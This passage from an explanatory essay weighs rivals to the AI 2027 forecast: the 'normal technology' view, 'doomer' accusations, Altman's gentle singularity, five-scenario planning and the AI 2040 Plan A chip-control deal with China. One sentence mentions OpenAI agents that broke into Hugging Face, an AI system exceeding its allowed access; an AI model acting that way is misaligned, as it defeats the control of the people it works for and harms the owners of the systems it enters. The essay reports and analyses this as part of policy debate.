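The most serious rival to *AI 2027*, "AI as Normal Technology", came out the same month. In it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. After a method is invented, someone has to build products with it, people have to learn to use them, and organizations have to rearrange their work. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned the buildings around them, which took about 40 years. Adoption will be even slower in hospitals and airlines, because mistakes there can kill people.

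The essay recommends resilience, which means making society better at absorbing harm whatever its source. It favours incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, research on risks and stronger defences against hackers. It opposes restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies, because one failure at such a company could then affect everybody. The essay gives regulators of medicine, cars and banks a reason to continue their work. People who oppose all new rules can quote its title, but its recommendations conflict with their position.

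Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) clarified the thesis five months later in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and that readers who had come round to their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it. Their claim is about how fast AI spreads through society, so how good any one model is neither proves nor refutes it. They have renamed their newsletter after the essay and are expanding the essay into a book for 2027.

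In late 2025 the magazine *Asterisk* published the two teams' joint list of points they agreed on. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that AI able to do everything people do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and Kokotajlo's team accepted that AI short of that would be a normal technology. Both teams wanted more transparency from AI companies.

The events of 2026 supported both sides. Todd found that AI's abilities had grown faster than almost anyone expected, and that the forecasters who expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now had been right, as one would expect if AI spreads slowly through the economy. But slow adoption would do little to delay an intelligence explosion, because the explosion would begin inside an AI company. The company could use its own model for its own research without waiting for customers, hospital boards or factories to adopt it. The OpenAI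 agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't depend on wide adoption either.

Narayanan and Kapoor's better defence is that research itself has slow parts, such as running experiments and judging which questions matter. The two case studies in which researchers rejected the agents' work support this claim, as does Tadepalli's argument about data.

### Science fiction and "doomers"

Other critics reject the warnings outright. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for turning Americans against AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes his claim as alleging a $1 billion plot. Wealthy donors did fund much of the early policy work on extinction. But Americans who dislike AI mostly complain about jobs, privacy and electricity bills, which are not the concerns a campaign about extinction would be expected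 to produce.

The dismissal is more reasonable when it rests on the forecasters' records. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. Two days after Coxon resigned, the conservative site Townhall published Bolt's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), which used Hinton's admission of error to argue against "doomerism".

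Hinton's mistaken forecast about radiologists is a fair reason to discount his dates. It is also a good example of slow diffusion, since radiologists kept their jobs even as AI got better at reading scans. But it provides very little evidence about whether people could control a machine much smarter than they are.

Sceptics also have track records. Todd recalls that when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would progress rapidly in mathematics, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". In November 2025, Marcus also claimed that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade, but Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI at the time was around 2030.

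People who use the word "doomer" usually favor deregulation, as the administration did when it tried to override state AI laws. But skeptics of intelligence explosion stories can still support regulation. Marcus thinks *AI 2027* is science fiction, yet he asked the US Senate in 2023 for a new agency to oversee AI. The administration's actions have also changed more than its language. Its officials had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models by the time Trump complained of "negative forces" in September 2026.

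### The gentle version

Sam Altman's June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" is the best-known optimistic account. He wrote that the takeoff had already started and felt much less strange than people had expected. In his account, wonders become routine, people find new things to do, and living standards rise. He expected AI to produce novel insights in 2026, which it did. He proposed first solving the problem of aligning AI with human wishes, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available.

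This story is convenient for a company that sells AI, but it has some support. People have absorbed major changes since 2022 with little disruption to the economy as a whole. However, an explosion could also feel gentle at first, because the early stage of runaway growth looks much like ordinary growth.

OpenAI's own position has become more cautious. By September 2026, its chief scientist wanted companies to slow down and governments to make safety rules mandatory.

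### Five futures and a plan

Forecasters can publish several scenarios instead of relying on one. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published five in 2025, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to a rapid takeoff. Legislators can then ask which policies would work in all of them. Incident reporting, for example, is useful in all five, while an emergency power to halt training matters a great deal in a takeoff but hardly at all in a plateau.

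A set of five futures has no single predicted date that can turn out wrong. It is also harder to remember than a single story, and readers may settle on the future they already believed in or assume that all five are equally likely. No published experiment seems to have compared the five futures with a single story, so their effect on readers is unknown.

The *AI 2027* team published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it but isn't listed as a co-author, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that it is "a wish list" rather than another prediction. The scenario starts in a world like that of *AI 2027*, but the United States makes only good decisions from then on. Other countries still act in their own interests, including by cheating.

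The plan depends on a deal with China that neither side has to take on trust:

1. Both countries control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and make.
2. They trace existing chips through customer records and the huge power use of data centres. The team thinks this would find 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres that each side can inspect.
4. They raise a shared ceiling on AI ability together, then stop for about ten years at the level of top human experts while those systems work on alignment.
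5. They allow superintelligence only once they can show that it is safe, around 2040 in the story.

The team estimates that a country that hid the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion in secret, so the plan's pause can't last forever.

Plan A describes a response that could work, which most stories about runaway AI lack. Alexander calls it a floor, meaning that voters should ask whether a politician's proposal leads anywhere better. But it also includes many new numbers that could prove wrong. In the story, a payment to every citizen rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, and a hostile reporter could mock that as easily as the 2027 date.

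The team moved the section on dividing up the galaxies to an epilogue because it worried that policymakers in Washington would find the section too weird. Lawfare's only report on how policymakers have responded is that Kokotajlo soon changed his estimate of how likely they were to adopt the plan. No survey or experiment has measured the public's response.

The November forecast creates a more urgent problem for Plan A. Alexander wrote in July that the technology for inspecting data centres would take one to two years to get ready. If AI can replace the best human researchers during 2027, it may arrive before inspectors can check anything. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of such AI in 2027 slightly below 50%. Given that uncertainty, he sensibly concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it fails when nothing happens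 that year.
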